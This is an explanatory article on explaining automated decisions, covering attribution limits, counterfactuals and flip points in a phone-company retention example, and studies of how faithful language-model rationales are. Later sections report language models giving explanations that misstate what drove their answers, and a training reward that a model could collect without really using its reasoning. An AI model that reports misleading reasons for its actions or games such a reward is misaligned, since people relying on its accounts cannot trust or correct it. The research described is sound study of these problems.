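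Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, the participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. Tests such as infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness are meant to settle these conflicts by checking explanations against the model's behaviour. Without such tests, a firm could run several methods and show agents whichever reason sounds best.

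### What an attribution cannot tell about changes

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a more general limit for attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the prediction minus the baseline prediction. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate curves, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own curve. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up slopes along a path from a baseline to the case.

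Suppose a churn model uses only one feature, the number of times a customer has contacted support. A customer with three contacts has a predicted risk of 0.40, and the average is 0.25. By completeness, the attribution must be the difference, 0.15. In one model the risk might keep rising after three contacts, and in another it might fall because customers who persist get their problems fixed. The attribution is the same for both models, so it cannot show whether a fourth contact would raise the predicted risk.

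An attribution of zero is no safer to interpret. It may mean only that the customer's prediction happens to equal the average, even where a small change in the feature would change the prediction sharply. Bilodeau and colleagues cite cancer-trial researchers who took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the survival results.

The theorem treats such questions as a test with two possible answers, for example "rising" and "falling". Specificity and sensitivity are the guaranteed rates of getting each answer right. For any test that relies only on a complete and linear attribution:

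Specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss scores 0.5 on both measures, and the theorem shows that no such test can guarantee a better combination. For any attribution and any behaviour near the case, the proof constructs a model with both by adjusting the curve further from the case.

This worst-case result applies only to models flexible enough to contain those adjustments, such as ordinary neural networks. It doesn't apply to linear models, where attributions recover the behaviour exactly. Attributions might also be more reliable on real models than on the ones in the proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They checked whether attributions could show if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every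 experiment. Simple slopes and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, though not reliably, and every method was close to guessing on images. The experiments did not include boosted trees, which the Padua group used, so they are less direct evidence about those models.

Developers may get better explanations by changing how they train the model. Chomiak and Miktus describe ExpO, which adds a penalty during training when simple local explanations fit the model badly. It reportedly improves the fit without reducing the model's accuracy. But a firm has to adopt ExpO before building the model, so it cannot improve the explanations of a model the firm has already bought.

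Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what the user wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to test it. Their example is whether changing ten features by up to 5 per cent can move the output by more than 1 per cent. If the output never changes faster than the inputs, about 20,000 runs will detect such sensitivity more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and by the same formula a single feature needs only five. For the customer with three support contacts, the phone company can run the churn model again with four.

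## Explaining why one action was chosen over another

If an agent is about to offer a discount and the system recommends a call instead, she will want to know why the call ranked higher. A list of everything that raised the call's score is not enough to explain this. Software can often find an explanation by changing an input, a price or a rule and rerunning the system until it recommends the discount.

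### Facts and foils

People usually ask why one thing happened rather than another. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) calls what happened the fact and the expected alternative the foil. People often leave the foil unstated. Suppose Elizabeth opens a door and someone asks why. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if he expected her to leave the door shut, but a poor one if he expected her to turn on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that equally well.

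"Because the customer is likely to leave" has the same fault, since a high risk of leaving is as much a reason to consider a discount as to consider a call.

The foil can also be another customer or another time. An agent might ask why the system recommends calling this customer but not his neighbour, or why it recommends a call today when it recommended no contact last month. The first answer could be that the neighbour has a longer contract, and the second that a pause the customer requested has ended.

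Miller notes that it can be hard to work out which alternative, or foil, someone has in mind. This is easier in a next-best-action system because the list of allowed actions is short and the agent could select the one she expected. Comparing the recommendation with the runner-up by default is riskier. In the retention example, the runner-up is leaving the customer alone, so the default explanation would not help an agent who was thinking of a discount.

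Contrastive answers can also be shorter. To explain why a program labelled an image "beetle" and not "spider", it is enough to mention the six legs, without describing the wings or eyes. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites the philosopher Ruben, who doubts that all explanations are contrastive. That dispute matters little to an agent who has to choose between two actions.

### The smallest change that makes another action win

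For a system with several actions, a counterfactual explanation is the smallest permitted change to the input that makes a different action rank first. If the reader asks about a specific alternative (the foil), the change must make that action rank first.

The standard method comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. Their example is a loan applicant whom a lender turned down on an income of £30,000 and would have accepted on £45,000. To find such statements, software searches for an altered record, x′, that minimises:

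λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real record, f is the model, y′ is the output the reader wanted and d is the distance between the two records. The software raises λ, the penalty for missing the target, until the output is close enough to y′. With several actions, the search becomes:

Minimise d(x, x′), provided that the foil's score at x′ is higher than every other allowed action's

The distance needs a common scale for days, dollars and complaints. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by its median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of people's values from the middle value, and add up the results. If that deviation is 100 days for the contract date and two for support contacts, moving the date by 50 days counts as much as removing one contact. This distance also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short. (It fails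 for a feature on which more than half of customers have the same value, such as having made no complaint, because the deviation is then zero.)

A search without further limits can produce nonsensical values. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance-exam score, then searched for changes to those inputs that would give each student an average prediction. The data recorded race as 0 or 1, but with a simple squared distance the search returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0. When they restricted race to 0 or 1, it returned earlier grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4.

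Rescaling the features fixed the grades. One student's explanation became "If your LSAT was 34.0, you would have an average predicted score". For both black students among the five examples, the changes needed for an average predicted score included being white. No student could act on that explanation, but it showed that the model's predictions depended on race.

Even when each value is possible, the search needs to stay close to records that real customers might have. *CF-OPT* (2024), which explains decisions that combine a prediction with an optimisation step, warns that a naive search through raw inputs finds adversarial examples, which are changes that flip a model's output by exploiting its quirks and mean nothing to a person. For example, "We would have offered a discount if he had used 4.013 gigabytes instead of 4.012" could be true of a churn model.

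Fernández-Loría and colleagues avoid part of this problem by removing evidence instead of searching through every possible value. If a bank's system flags a card payment made abroad, the software can replace the location with the cardholder's own country and check whether the flag disappears. They also require an explanation to be irreducible, meaning that changing all the inputs it names changes the decision, but changing only some of them does not.

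Suppose a recent complaint and an expiring contract are each enough for the phone company's system to recommend a call, and one customer has both. The recommendation changes only if both are removed, so the explanation has to name both: "The system would not have recommended a call if he had neither complained nor been near the end of his contract." The agent could not tell from two attribution scores that either fact was sufficient on its own.

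### Flip points in the retention example

The search can change prices and policies as well as facts about the customer. A flip point is the value of one quantity at which another action becomes the best choice, if everything else stays the same. For the customer worth $400, a call has an expected value of $328, compared with $320 for no contact and $292.40 for the discount.

The call's lead over no contact is its uplift times $400, minus its cost. The lead falls to zero at an uplift of 0.02 if the call costs $8, or at a cost of $16 if the uplift is 0.04. A discount of s dollars matches the call's expected value when 0.86 × ($400 − s) = $328, so s is about $18.60.

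| Quantity | Now | Flip point | New winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift from a call | 0.04 | Below 0.02 | No contact |
| Cost of a call | $8 | Above $16 | No contact |
| Value of the customer | $400 | Below $200 | No contact |
| Value of the customer | $400 | Above $2,180 | Discount |
| Cost of the discount | $60 | Below about $18.60 | Discount |
| Chance of staying with the discount | 0.86 | Above about 0.965 | Discount |

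An accurate answer to "Why not a discount?" is therefore "Because it costs $60. It would rank first only if it cost less than about $18.60 and worked just as well." Attributions over customer features cannot show this reason. The discount costs the same for every customer, so its cost is not a customer feature and receives no attribution.

Policies also have flip points. If the customer had asked the company not to phone for a month, the explanation "Without that request, we would have recommended a call" would be accurate.

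The flip point correctly describes the company's formula, but it assumes that an $18 discount would work just as well as the $60 one. The 0.86 applies to the $60 discount, and an $18 discount would probably persuade fewer people to stay. A manager who read the flip point as a forecast and introduced an $18 discount might therefore keep fewer customers than expected.

The table also shows why the choice of distance matters. Raising the discount's chance of success from 0.86 to 0.965 is only a 12 per cent increase, proportionally the smallest change in the table, but it nearly triples the uplift, from 6 points to 16.5. The first row is probably the most informative, because its flip point lies well inside the trial's interval of −0.01 to 0.09 for customers like her.

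The same idea works when thousands of customers share one budget, but the software has to work out the best overall plan again for each price it tries. *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* (2025) covers the case in which only quantities such as costs may change, while the limits on the plan stay fixed. *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization* (2024) deals with ties by distinguishing a "weak" explanation, which makes the favoured decision one of the best, from a "strong" one, which ensures that every best decision is a favoured one. At the exact flip point the call and the discount tie, so the system might still choose the call. The discount has to be slightly cheaper than that to be certain of being chosen.

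*Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization* also defines a "relative" explanation, which identifies a change that would bring the favoured decision within a set margin of the current result. With a margin of 5 per cent, the discount qualifies if it costs no more than about $37.67. This would suit a manager who prefers discounts for some other reason and is willing to give up $16.40 per customer to use them.

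### Advice on changing an outcome

Anyone with access to the model can rerun it to check the claim that it would have given a different answer if one factor had been different. People affected by the decision may take this claim as advice and believe that changing that factor would change their outcome.

Wachter and colleagues state that their explanations do not depend on how the world works. In their example, someone trusts a person because she is a Capricorn. "If she were not a Capricorn, he would not trust her" is a true explanation of his belief, even though star signs have nothing to do with honesty.

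Suppose a lender scores applicants by adding their income in thousands of pounds to twice their years in their current job, and approves loans at 50 points. An applicant who earns £34,000 and has been in her job for five years scores 44. With five years in her job, she would need to earn at least £40,000 to be approved. She finds a new job at that salary and applies again, but she now has zero years in the job, so her score falls to 40 and she would have needed the new job to pay £50,000.

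The explanation was faithful to the lender's model. It failed as advice because it assumed her time in the job would stay the same, when the obvious way to earn more would change it. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) describes the simplest causal case as one in which the features are independent and each contributes separately to the outcome. Advice based on a model's inputs is safer in that case, but income and time in a job are not independent. Even a change that won approval might leave her no more likely to repay the loan.

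Wachter and colleagues reply that accurate causal models are very difficult to build, and that simple counterfactuals are useful without them. A loan applicant who learns that a different income would have changed the decision can check whether the lender recorded her income correctly. They accept that a doctor choosing a treatment may need counterfactuals based on a causal model. In one of their examples, a patient learns that her diabetes risk score would be 0.51 if her two-hour insulin reading were 154.3. She does not learn how to change her insulin level, and she has no reason to think that changing it would prevent diabetes.

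In one setting, following such advice cannot harm the recipient. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (Vo, Chau and colleagues, 2026) considers a car insurer that recommends a change and discloses the prediction that would result from it. For instance, it might tell a driver that fitting a tracking device would cut her premium from £600 to £540. She knows what the device would cost her in money and trouble. If that is at most £60, she fits it, and otherwise she does nothing, so she is never worse off.

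An approximate description of the model offers no such protection. In an example from Vo and colleagues, a customer's risk score is the square of one feature, currently 5, so his score is 25. The insurer shows him only the tangent to the curve at that point, which predicts that lowering the feature to 2 would cut his score by 30. The change costs him the equivalent of 27 points, so he expects to gain 3. But his score actually falls by only 21, to 4, so he loses 6. Vo and colleagues prove that a simplified model can be safe for everyone, whatever their costs, only if it never overstates the benefit of a change that lowers the score.

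They also simulated 100 customers facing a more complicated curve. Explanations from LIME led 95 per cent of them to make themselves worse off, and approximations based on the curve's local shape misled 49 per cent. Recommendations with disclosed results misled nobody, even though the software generated them at random.

That last result also shows how little the guarantee promises. A random suggestion is harmless because the customer can decline it, and it may be far from the best advice available. The proof needs several assumptions:

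- The benefit is the model's score, such as a lower premium. Fewer accidents, or a loan the borrower can afford, do not enter into it.
- The customer knows what the change would cost her.
- She either follows the recommendation exactly or changes nothing.
- The insurer applies the same model when she returns.

These assumptions don't hold for the lender's applicant, because she could not raise her income without changing anything else. A recommendation of "a new job at £50,000, with zero years of service" would have remained valid if the lender had kept its model. Vo and colleagues tested their method only on simulated customers, so it is unknown whether real people can estimate how hard each change would be for them well enough to benefit.

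### Actions that belong to a sequence

A system may prefer a call today because of what it expects to do next month. Reinforcement learning, the method behind the sepsis system, handles this with action values:

Q(s, a) = expected total of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here s is the current situation, a is the action taken now, and each r is the reward at one step, assuming the system follows its usual policy after that action. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, for example, $100 two steps from now counts as $81.

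Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the usual rule for learning these values:

New Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (best Q in the next situation) − Q(s, a)]

Suppose the system estimates that a call is worth $300. It makes the call, which costs $8 and leads to a situation worth $340. If γ is 0.95, this result implies a value of 0.95 × $340 − $8 = $315 for the call. With a learning rate, α, of 0.1, the estimate rises by a tenth of the difference, to $301.50.

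A total of this kind explains very little, but designers can split it by type of reward. The following figures are invented.

| Expected over the next year | Call now | Discount now | Call's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription income | $420 | $432 | −$12 |
| Discounts, now and later | −$15 | −$75 | +$60 |
| Cost of contacting the customer | −$14 | −$4 | −$10 |
| **Total** | **$391** | **$353** | **+$38** |

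The last column gives a contrastive explanation. The discount would bring in slightly more income, but the company would give away $60 more over the year. The parts add up exactly when they all assume the same later policy. If agents ignore many of the system's later recommendations, every figure in the table could be wrong.

In *xSRL*, Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025) split the value into two estimates, one for completing a task and one for the risk of breaking a safety limit. They tested the result on 270 people, 30 in each of nine conditions. Participants watched videos of a simulated agent that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles while an attacker interfered with its actions. They then answered questions about what the agent would do at a risky moment, why, and whether it would succeed.

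| What participants saw | Correct, unprotected agents | Correct, protected agents |
|---|---|---|
| The two values at risky moments | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| A graph summarising the whole policy | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| The graph with the values added | 60.4% | 77.4% |

The values alone helped least. Adding them to the graph made no difference for unprotected agents, and the 3.7-point gain for protected ones is small enough to be due to chance. The published figures are also inconsistent. The graph's results for the three protected agents are 80, 40.2 and 73.3 per cent, which average 64.5, not the published 73.7. The graphs correctly predicted the protected agents' actions only about a third of the time, so a participant could give the expected answer using a rather inaccurate graph.

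Another approach is to show what would probably have followed the alternative action, using a world model, which predicts the next situation from the current one and an action. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, point out that this may not explain the choice, since a user who wanted the other action often already knows what it would have done. They trained a second model that works backwards to generate a situation in which the agent would have taken the action the user wanted.

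They tested it on 70 people, who watched a simulated robot fail to make coffee because someone had moved, blocked or removed an object. Everyone saw four snapshots from the video. A random group of 37 also saw an image beside each snapshot showing what the robot had expected. Participants chose the cause from 16 combinations of object and event.

| Change to the kitchen | With the images | Without |
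|---|---|---|
| Removed a non-essential object | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Moved an essential object | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Blocked an essential object | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Removed an essential object | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| **All four** | **64.9%** | **26.5%** |

The difference is large, and the two groups took about the same time. But Singh and colleagues deliberately trained the robots to cope with only one fixed layout, so a single misplaced object was enough to cause each failure. A customer's circumstances rarely differ from the system's expectations in just one visible way. The other group received no explanation, so the study doesn't show whether a written reason would have worked as well. Participants diagnosed the failures but did not try to correct them.

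Neither experiment involved sales staff or doctors, and evidence of this type is scarce. Saulières, who surveyed more than 250 papers, notes that counterfactual explanations are under-represented in explainable reinforcement learning.

### Too many answers, and answers that change

Even a simple decision has many valid counterfactuals. In the card-payment example from Fernández-Loría and colleagues, the payment might not have been flagged if it had been made at home, or if it had gone to a supermarket instead of a casino. The retention example has six flip points even when every fact about the customer stays the same. A company could show only the counterfactuals that mention the customer's behaviour and leave out those that mention its own prices. In the law-school example, a search that could not change race would probably have suggested a higher exam score and hidden the bias.

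Wachter and colleagues propose giving the reader several different counterfactuals, which their software finds by starting the search from different random points. Fernández-Loría and colleagues prefer to rank counterfactuals by relevance to the reader. Both approaches leave the company some freedom to choose which counterfactuals to present, but naming the foil, the alternative action being compared, reduces that freedom.

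Three of the six flip points explain why the call beat no contact. The other three explain why it beat the discount, so an agent who asks about the discount needs only these. The company can also set and record its ranking rule in advance, so that nobody picks the most flattering reason afterwards.

Counterfactuals can also change when the estimates do. If the company retrains its models and the chance of staying after a call moves from 0.84 to 0.85, the call remains the best action, but the most it can cost and still be worthwhile rises from $16 to $20. The discount would now have to cost less than about $13.95 to beat the call, so last month's figure of $18.60 is no longer correct.

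For staff, a range reflects the uncertainty better than a single flip point. Across the trial's interval for customers like her, the most a call can cost and still be worthwhile is anywhere from $0 to $36. A commitment is more useful than a range to someone deciding whether to spend money to follow the advice. The insurer can guarantee the £540 premium in writing for six months, even if it replaces the model during that time.

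## Rationales written in sentences

An agent on a call with a customer will rarely read a table of flip points, so most systems give the reason in a sentence. Four kinds of program can write that sentence, and they differ in how much information they receive about how the system chose the action.

| Writer | What it receives | What the sentence can be faithful to |
|---|---|---|
| Template | Values that pass a preset threshold | The threshold rule and the values |
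| Language model that rewords attributions | Attribution scores, with the name and value of each feature | The attribution, and the scoring model as far as the attribution is right |
| Language model that works from the customer's data | The data, but nothing from the scoring model | The data |
| Language model that also chooses the action | Everything that went into its own choice | Its own choice, though nothing guarantees this |

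### Templates

LinkedIn's sales system uses the first two designs. Zhao and colleagues explain that, for the templates, engineers give each feature a readable name, such as "Avg. product A usage for last month", and set thresholds for combinations of feature and model. When a value passes its threshold, the software adds the value to the message. The upsell template also includes the customer's renewal date and the predicted value of the opportunity.

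A template cannot add made-up facts, and it produces the same sentence from the same inputs. If the dollar figure comes straight from the model, the sentence states the prediction exactly. The thresholds are less reliable as reasons. Suppose the phone company's template prints "His data use has fallen" whenever use falls by more than 20 per cent. A customer whose churn score didn't depend on data use could still get this sentence, which would be true but wouldn't explain his score.

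The company can fix this by filling the template from the decision record. For the customer worth $400, the template could print "A call is worth $8 more than no contact." That number comes from the arbitration formula, so the sentence supports a claim about the choice, which few fluent rationales do.

The drawback is that somebody has to write a phrase and a threshold for every feature, and update them when the model changes. LinkedIn brought in a language model partly to make it quicker to add new models.

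### Rewording an attribution

In LinkedIn's second design, a language model first sorts the raw feature names into groups with readable titles, so that last month's and last quarter's figures for the same measure are in one group. Ordinary software then joins these titles to the customer's values and to the weights from an attribution method. Finally, a language model writes one numbered reason for each group, starting with the group with the most weight.

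The published example lists at least seven reasons why an account is likely to buy more of a product. One is that the customer made 125 hires in the past year, 30 of them at director level, which "indicates that the company is actively hiring". Another is a 23.3 per cent rise in a disguised measure, presented as a sign of brand awareness among job applicants.

The attribution shows that a feature had a large weight, and the customer's record shows the feature's value. Neither shows that the rise reflects brand awareness. LinkedIn deliberately asks for such interpretations because they give sales staff something to talk about, but a salesperson can't tell which part of the sentence came from the model's calculation and which from a language model's general knowledge.

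Even the numbers in a rationale can mislead if they mix percentage points with relative changes. In the same example, use of the product "changed from 23.5% to 77.9% (+54.4%)", which is a rise in percentage points. A few lines later, a rise from 61.1 to 65.8 per cent appears as +7.7 per cent, which is a relative change. Measured that way, use of the product rose by about 231 per cent. Both printed figures are arithmetically correct, but a reader who compares them will misjudge how much bigger the first change was.

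The text also explains only why an account is "likely" to buy more, not why the component that learns from staff clicks picked the action.

Zhao and colleagues report a 59.96 per cent relative improvement in a measure of renewals and add-on sales after the system's launch. They compared accounts in North America, where sales staff had the recommendations, with similar accounts elsewhere. The comparison was not randomised and covered the whole system, so it provides no separate evidence that the explanations helped.

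### A writer that works only from the data

In the third design, the language model receives facts about the customer but nothing from the model that ranked the options. A decision model such as Jev returns no reason, so any written rationale added to its output would be of this kind unless somebody ran further tests on the decision model.

The most detailed study of it is *Beyond Ranking Accuracy*, from Walmart's technology division. The researchers predicted which products a grocery shopper would buy again in the next order. For each pair of customer and product, they calculated 28 features covering the rhythm, frequency, and recency of past purchases, the shopper's general habits, and the product's popularity. They used two public datasets, from the delivery service Instacart and the data company Dunnhumby, and one internal dataset. They sampled 100 customers from each because language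 models are expensive to run.

Two conventional models, XGBoost (boosted trees) and a small neural network, ranked the products. Separately, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each received a card listing the 28 values for one product and returned a score from 0 to 1, the names of three features, and a short explanation for the customer. Another version of GPT-4o had different instructions and also received percentiles, which show whether a value is high or low for that shopper.

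The language models were poor at ranking. On the Instacart data, the customer went on to buy 40 per cent of the five products that XGBoost ranked highest, compared with 38 per cent for GPT-4o and 26 per cent for Gemini. On the other two datasets, the language models generally did worse than ranking products by how often the customer had bought them.

The researchers then tested the cited features. For each product they replaced the three features with typical values (the median in the training data), ran the conventional model again, and measured how much worse its ranking became:

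Masking gap = ranking quality before masking − ranking quality after masking

The table gives XGBoost's gap as the percentage-point drop in the share of its top five products that customers bought.

| Who chose the three features | Instacart | Dunnhumby | Internal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| SHAP, applied to XGBoost | 2.8 | 1.8 | 8.4 |
| Attributions from the neural network | 0.7 | 1.7 | 9.7 |
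| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.3 | 0.0 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4o | 2.8 | −0.4 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o with percentiles | 0.7 | −0.9 | 8.4 |

Masking the features that the language models cited clearly did more harm than masking random ones on the internal data, but not on the Dunnhumby data. With only 100 customers per dataset, a difference of a point may be due to chance, so the researchers also counted results over 18 measures (three kinds of score, three list lengths and two conventional models). Adding percentiles and changing the instructions improved GPT-4o's choice of features on all 18 measures for the internal data, but on only 7 for Instacart and 8 for Dunnhumby.

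It is fairer to compare the language models with attributions taken from the other conventional model, since those also come from outside the model under test. GPT-4o with percentiles beat those attributions on 10 of 18 measures for Instacart and 4 of 18 for the internal data.

A separate check compared the sentences with the features GPT-4o had cited. In 3,599 Instacart explanations, 99.6 per cent of the numbers agreed with the data. About 95 per cent of the kinds of reason mentioned were among the cited features, but the sentences left out roughly a quarter of the kinds they should have covered. GPT-4o was therefore good at putting evidence into words but much less dependable at choosing it.

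The masking test measures whether the cited features help to predict what customers buy. It doesn't test faithfulness, and the researchers don't claim it does. GPT-4o chose the features, but the test masks them in XGBoost. To find out whether GPT-4o's output depended on those features, the researchers would have had to change them on the card and run GPT-4o again.

The test also doesn't show that a sentence is faithful to XGBoost. Suppose XGBoost relies on a misleading feature and wrongly puts oat milk at the top of a shopper's list. A faithful explanation would name that feature, but masking it would improve the ranking, so the explanation would get a negative score. The score can also understate a feature's influence when features overlap. The 28 features include purchases over the past 30, 60 and 90 days, and if XGBoost uses all three, masking one may change the ranking very little.

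A sentence in this design can still be worth showing. A shopper can easily check "You usually buy this every 10 to 12 days, and it has been 12 days", and it is useful whether or not XGBoost used it. Putting "recommended because" in front can mislead, since that claims XGBoost did use it. The study proposes letting a conventional model rank the products, checking which evidence matters, and using the language model only for the wording. It adds that its experiments do not show that a language model writes the wording better than a template.

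### A model that chooses and explains

When a language model picks the action itself, its explanation could in principle draw on what produced the choice, or it could be a good guess at what a sensible person would say. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) measure the difference by testing whether the explanation helps somebody predict the model's other answers.

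Suppose a language model at the phone company recommends calling a customer with 21 days left on his contract, with the explanation that contracts ending within a month need attention. A second customer is identical except that she has 60 days left. An observer who has read the explanation will predict that the model won't recommend calling her. If it does, the explanation has misled the observer.

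Mayne and colleagues used other language models as the observers. Each observer saw a question, the answer, and a second question that differed in at most two features. It predicted the answer to the second question twice, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is called normalized simulatability gain:

Gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

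For GPT-5.2, observers' predictions were right 72.5 per cent of the time without the explanations and 82.05 per cent with them. The gain is the proportion by which errors fell, 0.0955 ÷ 0.275, or about 35 per cent. A gain of 100 per cent would mean that every prediction was correct with the explanations, and a negative gain would mean that observers made more errors with them than without.

The study covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets, including data on employees who might resign and customers who might respond to a bank's marketing campaign. In nearly all pairs, the second question was a real record from the same dataset, which avoids the problem LIME and SHAP have with impossible customers. Every model's explanations helped on average, with gains from 11 to 37 per cent.

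The gain varied widely around the averages. It was 42.8 per cent on diabetes cases but only 6 per cent on moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, where some smaller models had negative gains. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had the car drive straight on and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women. It explained that when the numbers are equal, one should not actively intervene. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved, again killing the men. An observer who believed the explanation would have wrongly predicted that the car would drive straight on.

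Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers who read it make the wrong prediction. Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations met this definition, depending on the model. The rate was 15.1 per cent for the smallest model, 7.7 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 6.4 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. An agent who reads 50 rationales a day from a model with a 7 per cent rate would see three or four highly misleading ones, with nothing to distinguish them from the rest.

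In predictions of who earns a high income, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when sex, race or age did. The models seem to have had trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts. Hidden prejudice was not usually the cause of the misleading explanations.

To test how much of the gain comes from a model's access to its own workings, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model that had given the same answer but came from a different family. Averaged by family, the gain fell by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points. They conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, and the difference is consistent enough to support that, though it is small. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9 per cent with the models' own explanations and 31.7 per cent with those from another family, so the replacements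 provided 88 per cent of the benefit. The share was higher in the other four families.

The explanations help partly because observers without them too often expect the answer to change when it doesn't. One observer made that mistake in 38.8 per cent of the unchanged cases without an explanation and in 20.4 per cent with one.

### How far such tests can go

Researchers disagree about whether tests like these measure faithfulness. Many earlier tests plant a misleading hint in the question and check whether the explanation mentions the hint's influence. Mayne and colleagues object that newer models are misled by such hints less often, which leaves fewer and fewer cases to detect. Their own measure avoids this problem because a model should always change its answers when relevant facts change.

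In 2024, Parcalabescu and Frank raised the deeper objection that many tests show only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another. Two outputs can agree without either describing the calculation behind them. This applies to simulatability gain too. If the phone company's model always behaves as though it follows the 30-day rule, an explanation that states the rule will get a perfect score, even if the model uses some other signal that coincides with contract dates in every test case.

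This objection may not matter to the agent, who wants to know whether the stated reason will hold for the next customer. Consistent behaviour is good evidence that it will. An auditor who suspects that the model is using postcodes as a stand-in for ethnicity needs more evidence, because the test cases may not include customers for whom the stated reason and the suspected one would lead to different actions. The objection is therefore a reason to limit what a good score is used for and to choose test cases that check specific suspicions.

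### Asking the model what would change its answer

A language model can also write its own counterfactual explanation. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models of different sizes on film reviews and on sentence pairs, where the model had to judge how one sentence relates to the other. Each model gave an answer, edited the text as little as possible to change that answer, and then judged the edited text. The flip rate is the share of edits that changed the model's answer.

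Larger models were much better at this. Each doubling in size went with a rise of about 12 percentage points in the flip rate. Larger models also made more of their edits to words that people had marked as the important evidence. (Size may stop helping at some point, since Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend among the largest commercial models.)

The most useful result for anyone designing a rationale is that the model's edits changed its answer less often when it was told to name the main reason for that answer first and then edit that part of the text. These edits were also smaller and matched human judgement better. A company that chose its instructions by how sensible the results looked would therefore probably have chosen this version and made its explanations less faithful.

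### Training models to disclose their reasons

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues tried to train faithfulness directly (*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, 2026). In one of their examples, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that he wants to be helpful. If inserting the word "secretly" changes the answer to say that he wants to take the credit, the word has influenced the answer and the explanation should mention it. If the answer stays the same, the explanation should leave the word out.

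The training used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when the explanation mentioned an inserted word that influenced the model's output or left out one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. The overall score is the correlation between influence and mention across many examples, so a model that always or never mentions the inserted word scores zero.

With inserted words, the score rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 and 0.40 for Qwen3, both with 8 billion parameters. The researchers also inserted hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". Hints are more relevant to a sales team, because a note in the customer's file that the regional manager likes discounts could sway a model in the same way. The paper reports scores of 0.66 and 0.61 for hints, but it gives the same pair for another training method, so one pair may be a mistake.

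That other method trained the models to say yes or no when asked whether the insertion had changed their answer. They learned to do this fairly well with inserted words (0.54 and 0.55), but they still failed to mention the word when explaining their decisions in sentences.

Training on one kind of insertion carried over weakly to the other, and only for Llama. The labels for what had influenced an answer came from each model before this training. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that part of the improvement may therefore come from the models' answers shifting towards those labels rather than from better disclosure.

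Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, used a different reward and found no measurable gain. Their model, Qwen3-8B, follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. The task has something in common with next-best-action work, because doing nothing is usually correct and both kinds of mistake have a cost. The model can decide at once or write out its reasoning first. The reward was:

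Reward = 1 if the decision is correct, or 1.3 if it is correct and also depends on the reasoning; otherwise 0

The training counted a decision as dependent on the reasoning if cutting the reasoning short would have changed the decision. This was a poor measure. When Mendi and Bent replaced the missing reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length, even more decisions changed. Interrupting the reasoning pushed the model back towards speaking almost every time, whatever the reasoning contained. So a model could get the bonus if its decisions depended on some text being there, even if it made no more use of the text's content.

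After training, the stated reasons matched the correct type of reason 47 per cent of the time, up from 38, but Mendi and Bent found no sign that they matched the model's own reasons any better. The two studies used different tasks as well as different rewards, so they don't show which reward is better in general. But Cheah and colleagues rewarded a model for naming a specific factor whose influence they had measured, which is a more direct target than whether the decision depends on the text.

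### Reasoning written before the action

Many recent language models write out working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Even though the trace comes before the action, it may only justify an answer the model had already settled on, so it isn't necessarily a credible rationale to show the agent. Earlier studies that Mendi and Bent cite found that some models reached the same answer even when researchers cut off or corrupted the trace.

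In their own experiments, the reasoning trace had a modest effect on the decision. Before the reasoning began, a small classifier using Qwen3-8B's internal activity could barely predict the decision (an AUC of 0.66, compared with 0.63 from the conversation text alone). By the end it could predict the decision almost perfectly, which is less impressive than it looks because the model had already written out its argument. Still, keeping the first half of the real reasoning brought decisions closer to the original ones than filler did, so the content made some difference.

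Asking for a trace also changes what the model does.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Spoke when it should have stayed silent | Stayed silent when it should have spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Original, without reasoning | 98.9% | 2.6% |
| Original, with reasoning | 23.2% | 57.9% |
| Trained to decide directly | 27.6% | 7.9% |
| Trained to reason, with the faithfulness reward | 25.4% | 47.4% |

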